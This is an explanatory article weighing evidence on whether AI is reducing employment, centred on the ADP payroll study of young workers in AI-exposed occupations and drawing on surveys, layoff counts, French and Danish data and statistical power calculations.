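Payroll records cover every worker an employer pays each month, so economists can use them to follow groups that national surveys cover thinly. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They report that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with employment of less-exposed workers of the same age. They call the figures descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The study first appeared in August 2025, and the August 2026 version extends the data to June 2026.

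### Who is in the sample

ADP's clients employ over 26 million Americans, but the study uses the records of only 3.5 to 5 million of them a month. They are full-time workers under 70 at a balanced panel of firms, meaning firms that appear in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. If the study included firms that joined partway through, a company that moved its payroll to ADP in 2024 would seem to have created all its jobs that year. But a balanced panel also excludes firms that opened or closed during the period. The results are similar when Brynjolfsson and colleagues include those firms, though ADP has few very small firms among its clients.

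About 30% of the records lack a job title. Where they can, the authors fill the gap with the same worker's occupation in another month. They then rank occupations by beta, the exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues, and divide them into fifths.

### Where the 19% comes from

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people who had exposed jobs at the start, there are now 89, against 110 for every 100 in the rest. The shortfall is:

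shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

Almost half of the gap comes from growth in less-exposed jobs, and some of that growth may come from people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs. A graduate who becomes a home health aide instead of a junior programmer widens the gap twice, by lowering exposed employment and raising less-exposed employment. If each group starts with 100 workers and five move from exposed to less-exposed jobs, the ratio is 95 / 105 and the gap is about 10%, although exposed employment has fallen by only 5%.

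The 19% also doesn't measure how many young people are out of work. In November 2022, the two most exposed fifths of occupations held about 57% of the age group's jobs. To catch up, employment in those occupations would have to grow by another 21% of its starting level, which is about 12% of all the jobs the age group had then. If each missing job meant one more unemployed person, the unemployment rate of young workers would have risen by around 11 points. No rise of that size has occurred. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Most of the "missing" workers must be in other jobs, in education or at firms outside the sample.

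The other findings are consistent with a change that affects a narrow group. Employment across all ages in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of widespread displacement. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less-exposed jobs offset most of the loss.

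Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to compare automated use, where people hand a task over entirely, with use that assists workers. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation (a typical-sized difference between occupations) of automated use. This difference shrinks with each older age group and is below one point for workers over 50. Employment growth shows no such decline with assistive use. The researchers consider this pattern their most direct evidence on how AI might be affecting employment, and it is hard to see why high interest rates would produce it. But the Claude records begin in December 2024, about two years after the gap began to open, so employers may have given more routine work to AI because they already had fewer juniors.

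Base pay has hardly diverged between more and less exposed jobs. That is a little surprising if demand for young workers has fallen, but firms rarely cut starting salaries quickly. The data also leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that score highest on exposure.

### Why the figure went from 13% to 19%

The latest figure, 19%, is the simple ratio above, with no adjustment. It is not directly comparable with the falls of 13% in the original version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* and 16% in the November version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which came from a regression that removed whatever happened to each firm as a whole. If a software company shrank by half in 2023, the regression compared its more exposed young workers with its less exposed ones, so the halving itself did not count. The six-point difference between 13% and 19% therefore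 does not show that the gap widened by that much in under a year.

| Data up to | Adjusted for changes at each firm | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| September 2025 | 16% | not reported |
| June 2026 | no longer the headline | 19% |

Measured the same way throughout, the gap grew from 15% to 19% in eleven months. Figures from before and after the change of method are not directly comparable. The paper justifies the change on the grounds that the simple ratio requires no modelling choices.

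That is a reasonable argument, but the adjusted estimates had also become less stable. The revision improved the matching of ADP's job codes to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. When the filters of the August 2025 version are applied to the new data, the estimated fall for the most exposed fifth shrinks from about 11% to about 5%, which chance could easily produce. For the next most exposed fifth, it grows from about 10% to 12%. With looser filters, the two falls are about 7% and 11%, and both are statistically significant. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that this sensitivity raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused. The ratio describes the sample well. The firm-adjusted figures come closer to isolating AI's effect, but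 they are smaller and depend more on the analyst's choices.

### What else could have opened the gap?

To test rival explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared changes in young workers' employment across more than 600 occupations, adding one occupational characteristic to the comparison at a time. If adding a characteristic shrinks the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, that characteristic may account for part of the gap. They did this for firms present since 2018, to include trends before the pandemic, and again for firms present since 2021.

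| Characteristic added | Gap, firms since 2018 (points) | Gap, firms since 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote adverts and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

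The standard errors, which measure the noise in each estimate, are 3 to 5 points in the first four rows and 5 to 8 in the last two. None of the estimates in the last two rows is distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and employers who borrow may have hired fewer juniors as a result. Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the gap, and the most sensitive occupations, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. However, the sensitivity measure is based on the effects of rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could miss an effect on technology or finance. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

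The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when office workers could work from home and many others lost their jobs. They have since lost about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those to the end of the pandemic boom and note that exposed jobs had returned to their earlier relative position by November 2022. The decline then continued for another 17 points, which the end of the boom alone would not explain.

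That addresses the idea that exposed occupations were merely returning to normal, but it doesn't rule out a cause that was already at work in 2022 and continued afterward. David Deming, a Harvard economist quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), dates the decline in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT's release. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that the declines become statistically significant only in 2024 when the fullest set of controls is used, and that factors other than AI probably drove the earlier declines. That explanation is plausible because few firms had adopted AI by late 2023. But the 19% figure covers all changes since November 2022, so it includes those earlier declines.

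Controlling for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap in one sample and cuts it by about two thirds in the other. Pupils and students lost a lot of teaching during the pandemic, so employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may itself affect graduates more, since language models are best at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. On that view, controlling for education removes part of the effect being measured, and the true figure lies somewhere between the estimates with and without the control.

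The effects of AI exposure and education are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves no highly educated, barely exposed jobs for comparison. The most useful evidence comes from occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree. Among these, employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed, and this gap extends to workers up to age 30. Poor preparation of graduates can't explain the gap, because most of these workers don't have degrees. In occupations where over 70% have a degree, employment of young workers fell and exposure made much less difference, which fits a general problem in graduate hiring at least as well as it fits an effect of AI.

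Managers find it harder to train newcomers remotely, so firms may prefer experienced staff for remote jobs. The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment* reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic. The bank's researchers compared younger and older workers while holding AI exposure constant. But the payroll data suggest that AI affects young workers more than older ones in the same occupation, and the comparison rules out AI only if it allows for that difference. According to Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds*, the researchers also found that unemployment rose by a percentage point among younger workers in jobs that can be done remotely, while it fell slightly among older workers in the same jobs.

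Lambert and Schindler, in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), make the most direct challenge. They studied online professional profiles and job postings and found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens considerably once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis on the ADP data and found that the link grew stronger. For each standard deviation of AI exposure, the junior share of new hires was 1.06 points lower in 2025 than in 2019, and 1.52 points lower once they accounted for remote work. Remote work appeared to reduce the junior share when analyzed alone, but to raise it by 0.59 points when analyzed together with AI exposure.

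Such a reversal is common when two characteristics nearly coincide, and here only two of the occupations that people can do from home are in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different samples, but they also note that they defined junior hires by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role. The two studies would therefore classify an experienced 24-year-old or a 40-year-old career-changer differently. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' own figures, nearly half of the 2025 decline (0.48 of 1.06 points) was already present in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only one month. Neither analysis is strong enough to reject the other, so remote work remains a plausible explanation for part of the gap.

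ADP's clients are larger than average and have a greater share of their workers in exposed occupations than the country as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large yearly survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the survey. The survey's margin of error runs from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 1.1, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

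The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, with gaps of 23.1 points in ADP and 21.3 in the survey. They disagree in education, health care and public administration, where ADP shows exposed jobs 7.4 points behind and the survey shows them 24.5 points ahead. The Census Bureau changed its weighting of the 2024 survey to improve its migration estimates, which may have distorted the comparison. Without the weights, the survey's national gap grows to 4.7 points, still little more than a third of ADP's. The payroll data probably show the right direction for the country but overstate the size of the gap.

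Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19% in the states where people use Claude most relative to the workforce, and it fell least in the states that use Claude least. An AI effect would produce this pattern, but the support is weak because heavy users of Claude probably cluster in states with many technology firms, which cut hiring for other reasons.

### Fewer hires, steady departures

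In the ADP data, the employment gap between more and less exposed young workers opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because more left. After 2022, departures from firms became less common in both groups, with at least as large a drop among the more exposed.

Slower hiring can quickly shrink a young workforce even if dismissals don't rise. Suppose 1,000 people aged 22 to 25 work in exposed jobs. Each year 40% leave the group, because they quit, lose their jobs or turn 26, and employers hire 400 replacements. If employers start hiring only 360 a year, the group shrinks to 960 after one year, 936 after two and 922 after three, and eventually settles at 900. Workers in their forties change jobs less often and take longer to leave their age group, so the same 10% cut in hiring would take much longer to show among them.

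A general hiring slowdown would hit young workers hardest even if AI had nothing to do with it. William Rodgers and Alice Kassens of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis describe the American economy as "low-hire, low-fire". According to Higher Ed Dive, they found that the employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds fell by more than two percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, while that of older workers hardly changed. They link about a third of the rise in youth unemployment to growing demand for AI skills in job adverts. This shows that employers want different workers, not that AI is doing the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that a general slowdown would not explain why the gap between more and less exposed occupations also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that require no degree.

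Government records show a similar pattern. In a Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired* (2026), Tucker found reduced entry into junior roles in official hiring figures, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Tucker also found that interest rates played a limited part and that trends had diverged before ChatGPT. These records cover far more employers than ADP's data, but they group workers by age and industry instead of occupation. They therefore count a bank's programmers and security guards as equally exposed, which makes them better evidence of the gap's direction than of its size.

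Several studies use the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 9 November 2026) found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among young workers. Workers in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they aren't leaving jobs faster.

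A simple formula shows how this raises unemployment. If a share *s* of employed people lose or leave their jobs each month and a share *f* of unemployed people find one, unemployment settles at about:

unemployment rate = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

If the job-loss rate is 1.5% and the job-finding rate is 25%, unemployment is 5.7%. If the job-finding rate falls to 20%, unemployment rises to 7.0%, although nobody is more likely to lose a job. A rise in unemployment in exposed occupations therefore does not prove that layoffs have increased. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found that unemployment among graduates in more exposed occupations had risen by 0.55 percentage points, and took this to mean that more of them were losing their jobs. Longer job searches would produce the same increase. They also found that employment in exposed occupations fell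 among young workers without a degree while the number of graduates there rose, which is consistent with payroll evidence that graduates are not the only young people affected.

In the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) traced most of the fall in young workers' employment to fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce into a job, as many students do when they graduate. Neither layoffs nor slower job finding among the unemployed explained it. The apparent conflict with Kaymak arises because he was explaining unemployment, while they were explaining employment.

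The way the survey records occupations helps to reconcile these findings. It assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked has no recorded occupation. If firms stop hiring new graduates as programmers, the number of young programmers falls but unemployment among programmers does not rise. Kaymak's method therefore detects only the difficulties of people who have already worked in an exposed occupation, while Atkinson and Yamco's also covers those who never entered one. Both studies are consistent with the payroll data in showing that the decline comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. One exception is a study of unemployment claims in California by Hyman and colleagues, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with a degree.

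Slower hiring also extends beyond exposed jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) finds larger falls in job finding and job switching among workers with high AI exposure than among others. But *Aggregate or Structural* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026), a brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, calculates that less-exposed workers account for about half of the overall fall in job finding since mid-2023, and calls AI exposure an important but not dominant factor. An earlier brief in the same series reports that between November 2022 and September 2025 the job-finding rate fell by 13 points among people with a strong attachment to work but by only two points among the rest. Weak attachment is common among the young, so age alone is a poor guide to who is finding it harder to get hired.

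### How large a rise could the survey miss?

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey to follow 22- to 25-year-olds who have left education and whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree, a group many expected to suffer most. Their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, because a new class enters the job market, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. They found no spike in unemployment, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without a degree.

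They then added graduates who want a job but are not actively looking, whom the official rate leaves out. This broader rate was nearly two points higher, but it also did not increase significantly in 2026. When they compared unemployment in 2026 with the characteristics of occupations, they found some evidence of a link with remote work.

This result is compatible with the payroll gap. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and works in a café counts as employed in the survey, but is missing from exposed employment in the payroll data. If many graduates had made such a switch, more of them should be in jobs that don't need a degree. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* cites New York Fed data in which the share of graduates in such jobs has risen only slightly in three years, so these switches can be only part of the explanation. The choice of baseline also matters, because if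 AI was already reducing graduate hiring in 2024 and 2025, comparing 2026 with earlier summers will understate its total effect.

A result may also fail to reach statistical significance because the sample was too small. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect of a given size. The survey contacts about 60,000 households a month and roughly two thirds respond, which gives around 80,000 people aged 16 or over. If one in 80 of them is a recent graduate who has a job or is looking for one, the survey reaches about 1,000 such graduates a month, or 3,000 over the summer. The survey interviews each household for several months in a row, so those 3,000 interviews include many repeats and may provide only as much information as about 2,000 interviews with different people. These are rough estimates.

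With a summer unemployment rate *p* of 7%, and *n* = 2,000, the standard error is:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.07 × 0.93 / 2,000) = 0.57 points

The average of four earlier summers is also noisy, which raises the standard error of the comparison to 0.57 × √(1 + 1/4), or 0.64 points. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the difference to reach significance in 80% of samples, the true rise has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 1.8 points.

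| True rise in graduates' summer unemployment | Chance that the survey detects it |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 12% |
| 1 point | 35% |
| 2 points | 88% |
| 3 points | over 99% |

A rise from 7% to 8% would increase the number of unemployed graduates by about a seventh, and the survey would fail to detect it about two times in three. Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore good evidence against a three-point rise but weak evidence against a one-point rise. Counting graduates who have stopped looking for work doesn't make small changes easier to detect, because the higher base rate of 9% is noisier and raises the smallest reliably detectable change to about 2.0 points. Comparing graduates with another group also adds that group's noise.

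Small samples are a problem for other users of the survey too. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* warns that they make its unemployment series by age and degree noisy, and EPI pools 12 months of interviews to get steadier figures. Pooling a whole year would hide the summer peak that Fairlie and Wu wanted to measure. The survey would need about three times as many recent graduates to detect a one-point rise in a single summer 80% of the time.

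## Which economy-wide figures would show that AI is displacing work?

Workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's payroll sample in November 2022, so employers could hire far fewer of them without visibly changing any national total. Displacement on a national scale should appear first in job adverts, then in redundancies and unemployment, and perhaps years later in output per hour worked.

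### Job adverts

In November 2026, the French credit insurer Coface and the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs published AI-LERT, an indicator that tracks job adverts registered with France Travail, the public employment service. The economists Axelle Arquié and Aurélien Duthoit compare occupations within the same sector, so that they don't attribute a fall in adverts for builders' office staff to AI when the cause is a slump in construction. They compare each occupation's adverts with the level in the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release.

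According to IT-Online, each additional 10 percentage points of exposure to AI went with 12.4% lower growth in job adverts in France by the third quarter of 2026. The same method gave 10.8% for Germany and 10.2% for Sweden. Suppose two occupations in one sector each had 1,000 adverts in 2022, and AI could automate 5% of the work in the first and 15% in the second. If the first still has 1,000 adverts, the French estimate implies about 876 for the second. If a slump has cut the first to 800, the estimate implies about 700 for the second. Ten points is a big difference on this scale. *The Next Automation Frontier*, the earlier study by Arquié, Duthoit and Subileau behind the indicator, estimates that only 13% of occupations have more than 30% of their tasks within reach of AI agents in the coming years.

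The timing supports an AI effect. Arquié and Duthoit found no significant link between AI exposure and job adverts before ChatGPT, but they found a gap from the third quarter of 2023 that has since widened. They say their results do not isolate AI's contribution. La Gazette France's *IA*, a press-agency report, omits that caveat and attributes 25,000 missing adverts in the quarter to AI.

Human resources shows why the caveat matters. La Gazette France reports that AI could automate 25.9% of the work in that field, and that its job adverts fell 42.8% behind the average of the sectors concerned. At 12.4% for every 10 points of exposure, exposure would explain a gap of about 32% at most. Either AI affects human resources more than the average estimate implies, or another factor contributed. That factor could be a fall in hiring, since firms that hire fewer people, for whatever reason, need fewer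 recruiters.

The French shortfall extends beyond entry-level jobs, unlike the age gap in American payrolls. It is 14% for jobs that require less than a year's experience, 19.4% for one to two years, 14.1% for two to four and 16% for more than four. Chance could explain the differences between these groups. All four figures exceed the overall 12.4%, so either adverts that state no experience requirement have a smaller shortfall, or the overall figure was calculated differently.

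Firms may also cut office hiring faster than other hiring when business is poor. *In February 2026, the business climate indicator has fallen back* (2026), from France's statistical office INSEE, put the employment climate clearly below its long-term average. Adverts are an imperfect count of jobs too. Libnanews' *IA in France* notes that employers may withdraw an advert, renew it or use one to fill several posts. If employers move office vacancies from France Travail to other websites, the count will fall even if hiring hasn't.

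Hiring data are firmer evidence. Libnanews reports on a Banque de France study of permanent contracts from January 2019 to March 2026. Among people aged 21 to 29, hires in the occupations most exposed to AI were about 28% below their November 2022 level, compared with 8% in the least exposed. The researchers don't attribute the whole 20-point difference to AI, because firms did not adopt it at random and the gap opened before the researchers surveyed AI use in early 2026.

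### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US-based employers announce and records the reasons they give. It has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023. The totals below come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and the AI counts come from *Американцы потеряли больше 200 тысяч рабочих мест из-за внедрения ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ.

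| 2026 | All announced cuts | Blamed on AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Employers have blamed AI for 214,218 job cuts since 2023, two thirds of them in 2026. That averages about 4,600 a month, compared with an official estimate of about 1.7 million layoffs and discharges across the United States in an ordinary month.

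The monthly count swings too much to track how much work AI is doing. It fell thirtyfold between May and October, but firms' use of AI did not shrink that much. A single large announcement can dominate a month. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, Procter & Gamble's home state, recorded 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of both figures. Challenger counts those cuts in November, though they would take place over four years, if at all.

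People Matters reports that Goldman Sachs attributes 208,000 US corporate job cuts to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, including 1,200 in October. Challenger's total up to October was about 193,000, with 1,265 in October. The October figures are so close that the bank may be counting largely the same announcements. If so, its total does not independently confirm Challenger's.

An employer's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused a job cut. Interfax's *Число увольнений в компаниях США в январе-ноябре упало до минимума* (2026) lists the main reasons given for US job cuts in November as market and economic conditions (25,107), AI (20,992), closures (10,074), restructuring (8,092) and voluntary severance (about 6,000). These reasons overlap, because a company can restructure when sales are weak and use AI to cover the work, but each cut seems to be counted under only one. Which heading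 is chosen affects the ranking, since The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026) reported that market conditions had only recently overtaken AI as the most cited reason for 2026.

Managers may have reasons to attribute job cuts to one cause rather than another. Investors may reward a company that says it is automating and punish one that admits it is losing customers, while a company that fears bad publicity has a reason not to mention AI. Some firms may also cut staff to pay for AI, in which case AI has caused the job losses without taking over the work. Readers also cannot tell from an announcement how many of the cuts the firm would have made anyway.

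Total announced job cuts give a rough check on whether AI is adding to layoffs. Cuts blamed on AI rose by 160% between the first 11 months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while all announced cuts fell by 41%. Government accounts for much of that fall, but the total without government still dropped by nearly a quarter. If AI is adding to the usual layoffs, other causes must have weakened a great deal. A simpler explanation for at least part of the rise is that employers are blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

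Weekly claims for unemployment benefits are the fastest official check on job losses, because people usually apply soon after losing a job. People Matters reports that claims fell to their lowest level of 2026 at about the time Challenger published its November figures. Claims data don't depend on anyone's explanation of why jobs were lost, but they leave out graduates who haven't been hired and most freelancers.

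### What employers report about their own firms

In 2026, the OECD surveyed more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers about AI. *The employment impact of AI*, from the OECD, concludes that the results do not point to widespread displacement. Changes since the OECD's smaller 2022 survey are hard to interpret because the earlier survey covered only manufacturing and finance in seven countries.

According to Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*, a Serbian report on the survey, 39% of employers that use AI had added staff in the past year and 11% had cut staff. Of those that had cut staff, 9% said AI was a main reason and another 24% said it was a minor one. AI was therefore a main reason for cuts at about 1% of the employers that use it (0.11 × 0.09), and a main or minor reason at under 4%.

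Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям* reports that 12% of employers that don't use AI had also cut staff. The similarity between the two groups doesn't prove that AI has no effect, because firms that adopt AI may have been growing faster to begin with. The percentage of employers cutting staff is also a poor measure of how many workers lost their jobs, and the OECD's analysts see a larger risk for people at large employers.

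Among employers where AI led to cuts, 38% froze hiring, 28% dismissed people and 31% did both. Nearly half said early-career staff had suffered more than experienced staff, and 9% said the opposite. These percentages come from few firms. Even if all 8,000 employers used AI, it would have played a part in cuts at only about 300 of them.

*Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*, from Hürriyet Daily News, reports that 28% of nearly 500 executives, lawyers and personnel managers surveyed in Europe by the employment law firm Littler reported job cuts linked to "actual or anticipated" AI use, up from 13% in 2025. The word "anticipated" means the figure also covers jobs cut before any software did the work. As an employment law firm, Littler may also reach an unusual number of companies that are planning redundancies.

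Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) summarises their accounts as few layoffs but reduced hiring. The following counts are from Qubit's Hungarian report, *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel*. At two companies, somebody had lost work because automation eliminated their job. Five companies had dismissed people who refused to use AI, and ten had hired people because of AI, mostly to introduce and support it. Two thirds of the companies said they were hiring fewer people than they would without AI.

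The two-thirds figure depends on each interviewee's guess about what would have happened without AI, and such guesses can mislead. Six start-ups built around AI estimated that without it they would employ four times as many people on average. But with four times the wage bill, they might never have raised enough money to open, so those jobs might not have existed without AI either.

Nine of the 58 companies had cut contractors, and one financial firm had let go of well over a hundred abroad. American payroll records and benefit claims would miss the job losses abroad, which could appear only in the statistics of the countries where the contractors live. All the companies are Anthropic's customers, and TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs* notes that firms that tried Claude and gave up are missing. This selection probably makes reduced hiring look more common than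 it is across the economy.

### Following Danish firms

Researchers in Denmark can check employers' accounts against a register of every wage payment. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) linked this register to an official survey of firms' technology use and identified the firms that first used AI in 2023. They measured how far each firm's employment had fallen below its earlier path, then compared adopters with firms that had not adopted AI.

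Adopters had fallen 6% further behind after two years and 11% by late 2025. Their employment in exposed occupations was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. They hired fewer people but did not lay off more, and wages were not affected. All of the gap comes from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which is hard to reconcile with the OECD's view that people at large employers face more risk. Large firms may take longer to act on AI, in which case later Danish data would show a gap among them too.

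A firm's past growth is an uncertain guide to its future growth, especially when the firm is small. Suppose a company grows from 20 to 30 people in a year and buys AI tools to keep up with orders. Extrapolating that growth gives 40 or more people the next year, so the company will seem to fall behind when its growth returns to normal, even if AI replaces nobody. Comparing it with firms that didn't adopt AI solves the problem only if those firms had been growing in a similar way.

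Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard also used Danish records, but their findings point less to AI as the cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that they found the same weak employment among young workers in exposed jobs as in the United States, but that employment changes at firms were unrelated to whether a firm encouraged AI use. If AI were replacing junior workers, the firms that encourage its use should have lost the most. The conflict may come partly from how AI adoption is defined, since a firm can adopt AI without encouraging its staff to use chatbots, and staff can use them without encouragement.

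Bonin and colleagues agree that AI's effect on jobs is too small to show up in national employment figures. Industries exposed to AI have lost jobs, but the researchers attribute only about a quarter of that loss to firms adopting AI.

### Unemployment and participation

Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) gives the US unemployment rate as 4.1% in October 2026, and the rate has been below 5% since September 2021. Stijn Broecke, an OECD economist, notes in Asianet Newsable's *OECD Economist Says AI Is Not Eliminating Jobs on a Global Scale* that many other countries still have very high employment.

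Low unemployment can hide some displacement because the rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If 600 of 1,000 adults have jobs and 25 others are looking for one, the unemployment rate is 25 / 625, or 4%. If 25 workers then lose their jobs and don't look for new ones, employment falls by 4%, but the unemployment rate rises only to 25 / 600, or 4.2%.

The participation rate, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, would fall if workers displaced by AI stopped looking for jobs. But it also falls as more people retire, so economists often use the rate for people aged 25 to 54. In 2025, overall participation in the United States was a little over 62%, and the rate for 25- to 54-year-olds was between 83% and 84%. Illness, childcare costs and longer study can still affect the rate for this age group.

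In Sweden, the overall figures don't show a change in who is out of work. Social Europe describes a report by LO, the Swedish Trade Union Confederation, which used public employment service records for 369 occupations. Between November 2022 and July 2026, the number registered as unemployed rose 45% in white-collar occupations and fell 6% in blue-collar ones. In earlier downturns, blue-collar workers suffered most.

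The LO report also splits occupations into quarters by AI exposure. The number of unemployed white-collar workers rose by 10% in the second-least exposed quarter, 41% in the third and 47% in the most exposed. But about 90% of white-collar workers are in the two most exposed quarters, so the 10% figure comes from a small group, and the increases in the top two quarters differ by only six percentage points. If 2% of white-collar workers had been unemployed at the start, a 45% rise in the number unemployed would take the rate to 2.9%.

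The report stresses that an economic downturn and higher interest rates coincided with the rise of generative AI. In its figures, new vacancies fell by 49% in white-collar occupations and by 28% in blue-collar ones, so employers wanted fewer people even where AI can do little of the work.

### Has the mix of jobs changed?

If AI displaces people from some occupations, the shares of workers in different occupations should change. Martha Gimbel and her colleagues at the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, measure this with an index that economists also use to study segregation:

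index = ½ × sum over all occupations of |share now − share at the start|

The vertical bars mean that falls count as positive numbers. The table shows an invented economy with four occupations.

| Occupation | Share at the start | Share now | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 30% | 24% | 6 |
| Programmers | 20% | 19% | 1 |
| Nurses | 25% | 29% | 4 |
| Builders | 25% | 28% | 3 |

The changes add up to 14 percentage points, and the index is half of that, or 7%. At least seven workers in every 100 would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

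In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale reported that the mix of occupations in the United States was changing slightly faster than it had when the internet spread. Its index of that change was about one percentage point higher than at the same stage of the internet's spread, but the shift had begun in 2021, before ChatGPT. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, the Budget Lab's 2026 work found little relationship between occupations' exposure to AI and changes in total employment, and still found none after adjusting for underlying differences between occupations.

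An index like this can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as an ageing population that needs more nurses. Survey noise also raises it, because the calculation ignores the sign of each change, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. Because the index measures only each occupation's share of employment, it would not change if losses were spread evenly across all occupations or if firms replaced junior programmers with senior ones.

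### Labour's share and output per hour

Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. It links two other figures:

labour's share = hourly pay / output per hour

If workers produce $100 an hour and earn $60, their share of output is 60%. If AI raises output to $110 and pay rises to $62, their share falls to about 56%, although they are better paid. A falling share therefore shows who gains from higher output, but doesn't by itself show that anyone has lost a job.

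The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated labour's share of US non-farm business output at 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The Stanford lab tracks the remaining share, which goes to capital, as one of 12 indicators of "transformation", its term for explosive growth driven by AI. In that scenario, machines substitute for people so well that capital's share approaches 100%. As of May 2026, the lab saw strong evidence of transformation in two indicators, mild evidence in three and none in seven.

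Capital's share of income is one of the two indicators rated strong, but it was rising long before AI chatbots. Growing market power among a few very profitable firms could also raise it, as could a change in how statisticians divide self-employed people's income between pay and profit. A clear acceleration after 2022 would be better evidence of displacement than a continued rise.

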